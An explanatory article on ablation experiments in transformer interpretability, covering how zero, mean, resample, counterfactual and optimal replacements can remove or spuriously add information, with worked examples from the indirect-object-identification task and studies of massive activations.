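# When ablation adds information instead of removing it

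## What is ablation, and what is it meant to show?

Ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites the output of one internal part during the run, and compares the result with what the intact network produces. If the result is much worse, researchers usually conclude that the task depends on that part. Ablation is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes it as a standard way to find which components of a language model are causally responsible for a behaviour.

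The output of a network's part can't be left blank, because the network does arithmetic on vectors, which requires a number in every slot. Taking a part out therefore means replacing its output with another vector, which the researcher has to choose.

### The parts of a transformer

Most ablation work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

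For what happens in between, many researchers use the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it. A layer holds several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. In the field's jargon these components "read" from the stream and "write" to it, and writing just means adding a vector. With $r_i$ for the stream after layer $i$:

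$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \sum_k \mathrm{head}_{i,k}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_i(x)$$

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A component can also be smaller, such as a single neuron or a single direction in the stream. A component's activation is the vector or number it outputs on a given input.

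Because the stream is a sum, a change to one early head can reach every layer after it. There is also a less obvious route. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give the formula for GPT-2:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the vector's entries. The divisor depends on the whole sum, so removing one head's vector from the stream changes the divisor and rescales every other component's contribution to the next layer. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an ablation changes that scaling.

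### A task to test on

Ablation results always concern some behaviour on some set of prompts. The most heavily studied case is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang and colleagues introduced. An IOI prompt names two people, repeats one of them, and stops where the other name should come. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this example:

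> When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The tempting wrong one is "John", the subject. Each prompt has a corrupted twin built on the same template with three unrelated names:

> When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for

No name repeats here, so the sentence no longer determines which person is the answer. The grammar, the shop and the flowers are unchanged.

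Other corruptions pick out different things, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses several for IOI. For instance, swapping the roles of the two people traces where the model represents the identity and position of the indirect object. It doesn't reveal a component that only detects that some name occurs twice, because that is true of both prompts. Changing all three names reveals the widest range of components.

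The usual score is the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

Since softmax exponentiates the logits, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and most of the rest must go to words other than the two names. Other ways of scoring therefore make the model look weaker. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task.

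Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over raw probability, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. They also rescale the logit difference so that 0 is the score on the corrupted prompt and 1 is the score on the clean one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still uses the IOI task, with the three-name corruption, in its section on locating circuits.

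### What goes in place of the activation

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $A(x)$ the activation of component $A$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $M_A(x, a)$ for the output when $a$ replaces $A(x)$. To get this output, we compute everything before $A$ as normal, set $A$'s output to $a$, and compute everything after $A$ from the altered values, without changing the weights.

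Most papers use one of five choices of $a$. In the table, $D$ is the set of prompts under study, $X$ and $X'$ are prompts drawn from it, $\pi(x)$ is the corrupted twin of $x$, and $L$ measures how far one output is from another.

| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What a head then writes on the John and Mary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $a = 0$ | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | $a = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ | Its average output over a reference set |
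| Resample ablation | $a = A(X')$, with $X'$ independent of $x$ | Its output on some other IOI prompt, perhaps from a different template |
| Counterfactual ablation | $a = A(\pi(x))$ | Its output on the Gary, Nora and Naomi prompt |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M_A(X,a), M(X))$ | The one fixed vector that does least damage across IOI prompts |

No formula gives $a^*$ directly. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

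Unlike the other four methods, counterfactual ablation uses a replacement that still depends on $x$, because the twin shares the template and most of the words. Li and Janson call this partial ablation and reserve "total ablation" for methods whose replacement carries no information about the particular input. The dependence is deliberate, because an experimenter studying names would rather not disturb the grammar as well.

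Mean ablation can amount to the same thing, depending on the reference set. Averaging removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts could still contain the information that a name is repeated, which is half the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the three-name prompts. They also averaged within each template, so that each position always held the same part of speech. This means their replacement depends on the input's template.

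Terminology is inconsistent across the literature. Miller and colleagues call the table's counterfactual ablation "resample ablation" and treat "activation patching" as a synonym. Heimersheim and Nanda list both terms among half a dozen names for copying activations between runs.

The result also depends on where in the code the replacement happens. Standard implementations stack the outputs of a layer's heads and multiply the stack by a single matrix. This is mathematically the same as adding up each head's separate contribution, but after the multiplication no slice of the result belongs to any one head. Huang found an existing implementation that zeroed a slice after the multiplication, and compared it with the correct version on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads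 did not overlap. This is an ordinary bug, unrelated to which replacement value is best, but the faulty code still produced a ranking of heads with no visible sign of the error.

### Measuring the damage

The logit difference only makes sense for tasks with one right and one wrong answer. A more general measure is the ablation loss gap, which Li and Janson define as the expected loss of the ablated model minus that of the intact one, with the intact model's own predictions as the standard of correctness:

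$$\Delta(M, A) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M_A(X,a), M(X)) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M(X), M(X))$$

For $L$ they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, so the second term is zero and the gap is the average divergence between the outputs with and without the ablation.

One could instead score both models against the true answers, but the two methods can give different results for the same head. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the logit of the right name in IOI. Ablating one of them may raise the logit difference, which counts as an improvement against the true answers but as damage against the model's own predictions, as any change would. Li and Janson prefer to score against the model's own predictions because the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes,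 and because a subset of the model could otherwise score better than the whole model.

### Is the part needed, and is it enough?

To test whether a component is necessary for a task, researchers ablate it and leave the rest of the network alone. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, they ablate everything else. The set they keep is a candidate circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the task. By the criteria in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), removing the circuit should degrade performance, and the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour.

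The sufficiency test depends much more on the replacement values. A necessity test on one head puts a single artificial vector into an otherwise normal run, whereas a sufficiency test keeps a few normal activations and replaces a great many with artificial ones. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, for example, consists of 26 heads, each at particular token positions, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They left the MLP blocks intact, but testing the circuit still meant overwriting about 99% of the attention heads' outputs. The circuit's output is therefore undefined until researchers choose the replacement values.

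Miller and colleagues describe a variant that starts from the corrupted prompt and copies clean activations into the circuit, to see whether this restores the right answer. This test is looser because the clean signal can then travel through connections outside the circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so the experimenter finds both. Now suppose that A or B alone is enough. Ablating one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant even though both contribute. Something similar happens in IOI. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A null result is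 therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

A positive result is also hard to interpret, because breaking almost any sizeable piece of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani controlled for this by comparing each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type. Across five models, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating the random set on most of their six tasks. But for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with the other. So these components are necessary for the circuit's own task, but they are about as necessary for the other tasks.

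### What the inference takes for granted

Controls of this kind address which components to ablate and what to compare them with, but not whether ablation adds an effect of its own. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity". It acknowledges that zeros can produce unusual activations, but says every variant follows the same principle of removing the head and measuring what changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that ablating a circuit shows that the chosen ablation affects behaviour on the prompts tested, but not yet that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

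The effect of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Huang acknowledges that a head never outputs exactly zero in training, so part of the measured effect could come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input. Li and Janson separate deletion, the loss of the information the component carried, from spoofing, the effect of the information the replacement passes to later layers. If only deletion mattered, every total ablation of a component should do the same damage, since each removes everything the component carried about the input. But on IOI, the average gap over GPT-2 small's heads and MLP blocks is about 17 times as large under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. Judging a component's importance from a single ablation therefore requires assuming that the measured change reflects only what was removed.

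## How can a removal tell the network something false?

Later layers process a replacement vector as they would a real activation, because nothing marks it as a replacement. If the vector resembles what the component writes on some other input, those layers compute as though they had received that input. An ablation can therefore lower performance for reasons that have little to do with the information the component supplied.

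### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which is the loss of what the component carried. The network may treat $x$ as some other input $x'$. If the replacement $a$ contradicts what the untouched components still carry about $x$, the network may instead treat $x$ in a way it never treated any training input. The later layers learned only from combinations that came up in training, so they may not respond sensibly to a contradictory one.

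In an idealised version of the IOI task, a single head carries the identity of the repeated name. On the John and Mary prompt this head marks "John", and later heads then favour "Mary". Deleting that information should leave the two names about level, with a logit difference near 0. Suppose the experimenter instead inserts the head's output from a prompt in which Mary buys the flowers. The later heads then favour "John", and the logit difference falls to about −3.56, the negative of the average that Wang and colleagues measured on normal runs. This fall is twice what deletion alone would cause. Spoofing by contradiction occurs if a second, untouched head also marks "John", because the later layers then receive two repeated names from a prompt that has only one.

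### A classifier with two inputs

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and two labels. The classifier depends entirely on component $A$ to tell the inputs apart. Its outputs are $M(x) = (1, 0)$ and $M(x') = (0, 1)$, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ablated output $q$ from the intact output $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

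Suppose the input is $x$. Without the information in $A$, a model that responded rationally would give each label equal probability, so $q = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the loss is $1 \cdot \log(1/0.5) = \log 2$. If the experimenter instead inserts $A(x')$, then $q = (0, 1)$. The model gives the correct label zero probability, so the loss is infinite.

Li and Janson's paper gives the first loss as $\log 0.5$, which must be a mistake, because a divergence can't be negative. Sudan and Kim (2006) work out the same pair of distributions in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on information theory and get $\log 2$.

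The infinity comes from the classifier's absolute certainty, but a gap remains without it. Let the intact outputs be $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0.99)$. The KL divergence from the intact output, in natural logarithms, is now 0.64 for even odds and 4.50 for the wrong activation. If the two inputs are equally likely, resample ablation draws the wrong activation half the time, so its average divergence is 2.25. That is about three and a half times the divergence from losing the information, even though the random draw has no connection to the actual input.

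The even-odds answer is an idealisation. In this toy case, some value of $A$ does produce it if the output changes continuously with $A$, because the probability of the first label falls from near 1 to near 0 as the value moves from $A(x)$ to $A(x')$, and so must pass 0.5. But that value need not be zero or the average of the two activations. A network with more labels may have no neutral value, and Li and Janson accept that every possible value of a component may convey at least weak information to the rest of the model.

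### Total and partial ablation

A total ablation replaces $A(x)$ with a value that is statistically independent of the input $X$, either a constant or a random draw. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, and so is adding random noise to $A(x)$, because the noisy value still depends on $A(x)$.

Small details of the code can turn a total ablation into a partial one. Li and Janson take a separate mean at each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would cover only that prompt and so would equal the activation it replaces. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

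Whether an ablation is total or partial matters when two ablations of the same component give different losses. If both are total, the extra loss from the worse one has to come from spoofing. If one is partial, the comparison is ambiguous, because the partial ablation may do less damage either by spoofing less or by leaving useful information behind.

### What "adding information" can mean

The claim that an ablation adds information can mean three things. The edited activation might carry more Shannon information about the input or the label than the original did. The replacement might pass a false signal to later layers. Or the edit might put the network in an out-of-distribution state, one that almost never occurs in normal running. A theorem rules out an increase in Shannon information for most ablations, but it doesn't apply to the other two meanings.

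Shannon information measures statistical dependence. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain $X$ is, and the mutual information $I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$ measures how much learning $Z$ reduces that uncertainty on average. In the two-input classifier, with equally likely inputs, $A$ holds one bit of information about the input and any constant holds none.

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Let $Z$ be an edited version of the activation $A$, made by a procedure that sees $A$ and nothing else about the input. The procedure may use random numbers, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note in their statement of the result. Then

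$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;A)$$

The proof takes two lines. The information that $A$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $X$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(X;(A,Z)) = I(X;Z) + I(X;A \mid Z) = I(X;A) + I(X;Z \mid A)$$

The last term is zero because $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $A$, so someone who knows $A$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$. Since $I(X;A \mid Z)$ can't be negative, the inequality follows. The two sides are equal when $I(X;A \mid Z) = 0$, which means the edit has lost no information about $X$. The same argument works with the label in place of $X$, as long as the activation depends on the label only through the input. Xie summarizes the theorem in *Lecture 4* of a Duke University course as the principle that no clever manipulation of data can improve inference.

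This covers zeroing, averaging and projecting out a direction. An average or direction that the researcher fits in advance counts as part of the fixed procedure because it doesn't change with each new input. Resampling is less obvious because $A(X')$ is a real activation and can contain a lot of detail, but that detail is about $X'$. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a noisy channel can create new information, all of it irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain.

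The theorem doesn't cover edits that depend on more than the activation. An edit that also uses the label can add information about the label. Counterfactual ablation computes its replacement from the corrupted twin, so the bound for $A(x)$ doesn't apply to it. For example, a head might write the same vector on every prompt with a repeated name but vary with the template on three-name prompts. Counterfactual ablation would then add information about the template that the head's normal activation on an IOI prompt doesn't contain.

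### How a signal with no information can still mislead

Mutual information depends on the true probabilities, whereas the damage done by an ablation depends on how later layers respond to the vector. The weights of those layers reflect what the vector meant before the ablation.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) is about how to measure what a representation contains, but it gives an example that closely matches spoofing. An agent has to predict a target with $c$ equally likely classes. It receives a signal that also takes one of $c$ classes but is independent of the target, so their mutual information is zero. The agent wrongly believes that the signal and target agree more often than chance, so after seeing the signal it gives the matching class a probability of $2/(c+1)$ and every other class $1/(c+1)$.

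With two classes, that is 2/3 for the match and 1/3 for the alternative. The match is right half the time, so the agent's average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 \approx 1.085 \text{ bits}$$

Without the signal, the agent would have given even odds and lost exactly 1 bit. With the signal, its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its stated probabilities, drops from 1 bit to about 0.92. The signal has made the agent more confident and less accurate. Pimentel and Cotterell define Bayesian mutual information as the agent's expected loss without the signal minus its expected loss with it. Here it is about −0.085 bits.

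Resample ablation puts a network's later layers in much the same position. During training, the component's output reliably tracked the input, and the weights came to depend on that relationship. The experimenter then breaks the relationship without changing the weights. Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that an agent can correct itself with more data. Under certain conditions, including that the true distribution is among its possible beliefs, the information it extracts from a signal converges to the true mutual information, which is zero for an independent signal. An ablated network can't correct itself this way, because nobody retrains it between the ablation and the measurement.

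The theorem also holds whether or not the edited state resembles those the network normally receives. Adding the same enormous vector to a component's output on every input leaves its mutual information with the input unchanged, because anyone who knows the vector can subtract it. But the network has never received anything like the result. Since no information is lost in this case, any damage comes from what the edit added.

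### What a limited reader can extract

The inequality also assumes a reader who can make use of every statistical dependence, however deeply buried. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with a restricted one. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much a signal $S$ helps the best of them to predict a label $Y$:

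$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](y)] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[s](y)]$$

The left term is the lowest expected loss without the signal, whose absence is written $\varnothing$, and the right term is the lowest expected loss with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information.

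Processing can help a restricted reader. Xu and colleagues use the example of a message under RSA encryption. With the public key and unlimited computation, one can recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the reverse, so both carry the same Shannon information about any label. But for a language model, decrypting the message raises the usable information from about zero to a useful amount. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for Shannon information.

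Pimentel and Cotterell's second example is closer to what interpretability researchers do to activations. The probability of a label depends on how far a count lies above or below its average, and the agent doesn't know the average. Subtracting the average from every count is reversible, so the Shannon information stays the same, but the agent now predicts better.

Ablation can give later layers of a transformer more information because they receive only the sum of what earlier components wrote. Suppose one head writes +1 or −1 according to the label. Another writes +1 or −1 along the same direction according to an unrelated feature of the prompt, and all four combinations are equally likely. Taken separately, the two outputs carry 1 bit about the label. Their sum is 2 or −2 half the time, which reveals the label, and 0 the other half, which leaves even odds. The sum therefore carries only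 half a bit on average. If the experimenter zeroes the unrelated head, the sum matches the label and carries the full bit.

The theorem still holds here. The two outputs together carry no more information about the label than before, and the edit had to act on the second head separately because no function of the sum alone could have undone the mixing. But the information available in the residual stream has doubled. If performance improves after an ablation, the ablation may have uncovered information that was already in the network, without the replacement supplying any.

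These measures make different assumptions about what reads the signal. Xu and colleagues allow a new predictor for each signal and require $\mathcal{V}$ to include predictors that ignore the signal. Usable information is therefore never negative on average, although *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single example. This definition suits a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations after editing them. The network's own later layers are one fixed predictor, which can't start ignoring a component when its output becomes meaningless. Those layers can therefore do badly even when usable information is zero, and a probe's failure to find a concept doesn't guarantee that the edit was neutral for the network.

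### Unfamiliar states and false messages

Many researchers discuss the whole problem, including spoofing by contradiction, in terms of out-of-distribution states. Li and Janson argue that this idea fits badly inside a network. One can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing that neuron alone produces a combination that would practically never occur, whatever the new value is. By this standard nearly every ablation is out of distribution, and the label therefore can't separate good ablations from bad ones.

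An unfamiliar state can also be harmless. Suppose a neuron passes positive inputs on unchanged, outputs zero for negative ones, and receives inputs between −3 and 3 in normal runs. If the experimenter changes an input of −2 to −50, the network enters a state it has never been in, but the neuron still outputs zero, so nothing downstream changes. In Li and Janson's terms, no spoofing occurs when the original and the replacement are equivalent for later computation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) likewise counts a divergence as harmless if its direction doesn't affect later computation.

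Spoofing without any unfamiliar state is just as easy to construct. Suppose an experimenter replaces the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position, with the stream from the prompt in which Mary buys the flowers. Every later activation then exactly matches a normal run on that prompt, and the model answers "John" with its usual confidence. A detector for abnormal activations in those layers would find nothing, yet the logit difference would fall about twice as far as the loss of the information can explain.

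## What happens when a component is set to zero or to its mean?

Zero and the mean are the usual constants in ablation experiments. Neither comes from any particular prompt, which makes both look neutral, but they remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when post-training turns language models into reasoning models, separates the two methods by splitting a head's output at token position $t$:

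$$a_t(x) = \mu_t + \delta_t(x)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta_t(x)$ is the difference between its output on $x$ and that average. Mean ablation removes only $\delta_t(x)$. Zero ablation also removes $\mu_t$, which is the same on every prompt.

### Why zero doesn't mean "off"

During training, later layers adapt to the outputs a component produces. If those outputs were around 100, an output of 0 is as far from what the later layers were trained on as an output of 200. Li and Subramani, who used zero ablation in their main experiments, acknowledge that zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

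The effect of zeroing a head can even depend on how the network splits constant terms between the head and the rest of its layer. In GPT-2, each head adds a fixed vector, its value bias, to whatever it copies from other positions, and each layer adds another fixed vector to the sum of its heads' outputs. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its bias contributes the same amount on every prompt. Suppose we change one head's bias so that its output shifts by some vector $v$, and subtract $v$ from the layer's fixed vector. The two changes cancel, so the altered network gives the same output as the original on every input. But zeroing the head has a different effect in the two networks, because in the altered one it also removes $v$ and leaves $-v$ in place. Mean ablation has the same effect in both, because the head's mean also shifts by $v$.

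Zero ablation is somewhat easier to justify in a network trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. The 2022 post *Causal scrubbing*, which objects to both zero and mean ablation, acknowledges this but adds that it is rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally. Standard dropout also zeroes scattered individual entries and scales up the rest to compensate, so it almost never removes a whole head.

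### Losing the constant part

An attention head may do little except add the same vector to the residual stream on every input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who points out that if a head always adds 100, zeroing it could badly damage the model even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input. The paper studies a transformer that predicts number sequences, and its first-layer heads seem to be of this kind. Replacing their outputs with means over 1,000 samples raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

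Large language models contain much more extreme constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than a typical entry and nearly the same on every text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Each text has at most four such entries, whereas the stream after a given layer has roughly 40,000 entries in total for a short sentence.

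Sun and colleagues set these few entries to zero at the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token, so lower is better) went from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they used the entries' means instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries also did no harm. Zeros and means both erase whatever the massive entries held about the text, so lost information can't explain the collapse, which happens because later layers depend on the constant value that zeroing removes.

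*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
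| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |

Zeroing was also harmless in GPT-2. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, so an experimenter can't easily predict whether zeroing a large constant will make a model collapse.

### How normalisation spreads the damage

Zeroing a component also changes how strongly later layers receive the components that the experimenter left alone. Suppose the stream has two entries, component P writes $(3,0)$ and component Q writes $(0,4)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let normalisation divide the stream by its length, as Li and Janson do in their summary of the transformer. The sum is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the next layer receives

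$$\frac{(3,4)}{5} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

If we zero Q, the stream becomes $(3,0)$, its length is 3, and the next layer receives $(1,0)$. P still writes what it wrote before, but the next layer now receives 1.0 from it instead of 0.6. Many recent models divide by the root mean square of the entries instead of the length. This changes the numbers, but P's contribution still grows by a factor of 5/3.

This can produce a false finding. Suppose the model's logit difference is five times the first entry of the normalised stream. Q contributes nothing directly to this difference, yet zeroing Q raises it from 3 to 5, and raises the odds for the right answer from about 20 to 1 to about 148 to 1. An experimenter who didn't know about the normalisation would conclude that Q had been suppressing the right answer.

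The size of the effect depends on how much of the stream the ablation removes. If the removed vector is at right angles to the rest and accounts for a fraction $f$ of the stream's squared length, normalisation multiplies everything else by $1/\sqrt{1-f}$. In the example, $f$ is 16/25. For a head with $f = 0.01$, the rest grows by only 0.5%, so the effect is easy to overlook in tests of single heads. The effect matters more in a sufficiency test, which overwrites most of the network.

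Normalisation also matters for massive activations, which, as Owen and colleagues note, distort the denominator. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive entries are both at the first token, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781 and a combined length of about 1,486. If the token's other 5,118 entries all had the median magnitude of 0.4, their combined length would be about 29. By this rough estimate, zeroing the two massive entries would multiply all the others by about 50 after normalisation.

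Mean ablation avoids this when the component's output is nearly constant, but not in general. If Q writes $(0,4)$ on half of all prompts and $(0,-4)$ on the rest, its mean is $(0,0)$, and mean ablation rescales P exactly as zeroing does. Parts of vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when averaged, so the mean of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length.

### Why the first position often stays untouched

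Language models usually receive a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. In the models discussed here, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at this first position are identical for every prompt. Zeroing them would delete no information about the prompt, and any damage it caused would be spoofing. Li and Janson therefore leave the first position unchanged when they zero a component.

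The damage could be large, because heads use this position heavily. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. Often most of it goes to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), heads copy nearly the same values from sink tokens at all positions and on all inputs, so these values work as a bias added to the attention output. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit bias of this kind, the massive activations disappeared. They suggest that the first token is a convenient place for such constants because every training text has one.

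Even without a special token, the first position changes little between texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that from a certain layer on, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input. The paper also reports that removing attention sinks completely made models worse, but moderately weakening them improved results.

Exempting the first position from ablation protects only what the network stores there. If an experimenter zeroes a head at all later positions, those positions still lose the constant that the head would have copied from the first one.

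### A mean that no prompt produces

Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the mean itself may be a value that the component never takes. Suppose a component outputs $+1$ on half of all prompts and $-1$ on the other half, and a later unit computes

$$u = \max(0,\ 1 - |a|)$$

On every real prompt, the component's output $a$ satisfies $|a| = 1$, so the unit's activation $u$ is 0. The mean of $a$ is 0, and setting $a$ to 0 makes $u = 1$. Mean ablation therefore switches on a unit that is inactive on every real prompt, and any effect the unit has on later layers is measured as an effect of the ablation. Zero ablation does the same thing here because the mean is 0.

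An MLP block can build such a unit from three ordinary neurons, because $u$ equals $\max(0,a+1) - 2\max(0,a) + \max(0,a-1)$. Training wouldn't correct the unit's behaviour at 0, since $a$ is never 0 on a training input. The unit also responds to the mean when the split is uneven. If $+1$ comes up 90% of the time, the mean is 0.8 and the unit outputs 0.2.

Components with two clusters occur in practice. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the distribution of values for individual entries of the attention output in the language model RoBERTa. One entry's distribution has two peaks, neither at zero. But most have a single, roughly symmetric peak around zero, which the paper gives as the reason zero and mean ablation usually work quite well.

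Pochinkov and colleagues propose using the most common value instead, which they call peak ablation. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models and measured how often the model's top prediction was right. For Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. But peak ablation did worst in RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons ablated, where accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak. Peak ablation also has a drawback when a component's values form two clusters. In the example above, the peak would be $+1$ or $-1$, so the later unit would stay inactive, but the network would receive a definite and often false signal on every prompt.

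### When the mean is the best constant

There is a case in which mean ablation is exactly right. Suppose we have to guess a component's output $A$ with a single vector $a$, and the penalty is the squared distance. With $\mu$ for the mean of $A$, the expected penalty splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - A\|^2 = \|a - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|A - \mu\|^2$$

Only $\|a-\mu\|^2$ depends on the guess, and it is zero when $a = \mu$.

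This concerns the distance between activations, whereas an experimenter cares about the model's output. Li and Janson give conditions under which the result carries over. The output must be linear in the component, so that it has the form $M(X)\,a + b(X)$, where the matrix $M(X)$ and the vector $b(X)$ come from the rest of the network. $M(X)$ must also be independent of $A(X)$. The expected squared change in the output is then

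$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M(X)(a - A(X))\|^2 = (a-\mu)^\top S\,(a-\mu) + \text{constant}, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[M(X)^\top M(X)]$$

The quadratic term can't be negative, so $a = \mu$ is again the best choice. Under these conditions, mean ablation and optimal ablation are the same, provided the loss is the squared error.

Independence is a demanding condition, because $M$ and $A$ both depend on the same prompt. Let $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and suppose later layers multiply it by 3 when it is $+1$ and by 1 when it is $-1$. We then have to minimise

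$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2$$

The best constant is 0.8, which gives an expected squared error of 1.8, compared with 5 at the mean of 0. Most networks are also nonlinear, and Li and Janson conclude that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice for highly nonlinear models.

### The mean over which prompts?

The value used in mean ablation depends on the reference set the experimenter averages over. Suppose a head writes 1 along some direction on French prompts and 0 on English ones, and later layers use this to choose the language of the answer. If an experimenter mean-ablates the head on a French prompt using a reference set of French prompts, the mean is 1, nothing changes, and the head looks irrelevant. With English prompts, the mean is 0, and the model may answer in English. With an even mixture, the mean is 0.5, a value the head never produces. Each result is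 correct for its reference set, but none of them measures the head's importance in general. Miller and colleagues point out that the experimenter also has to choose the size of the reference set.

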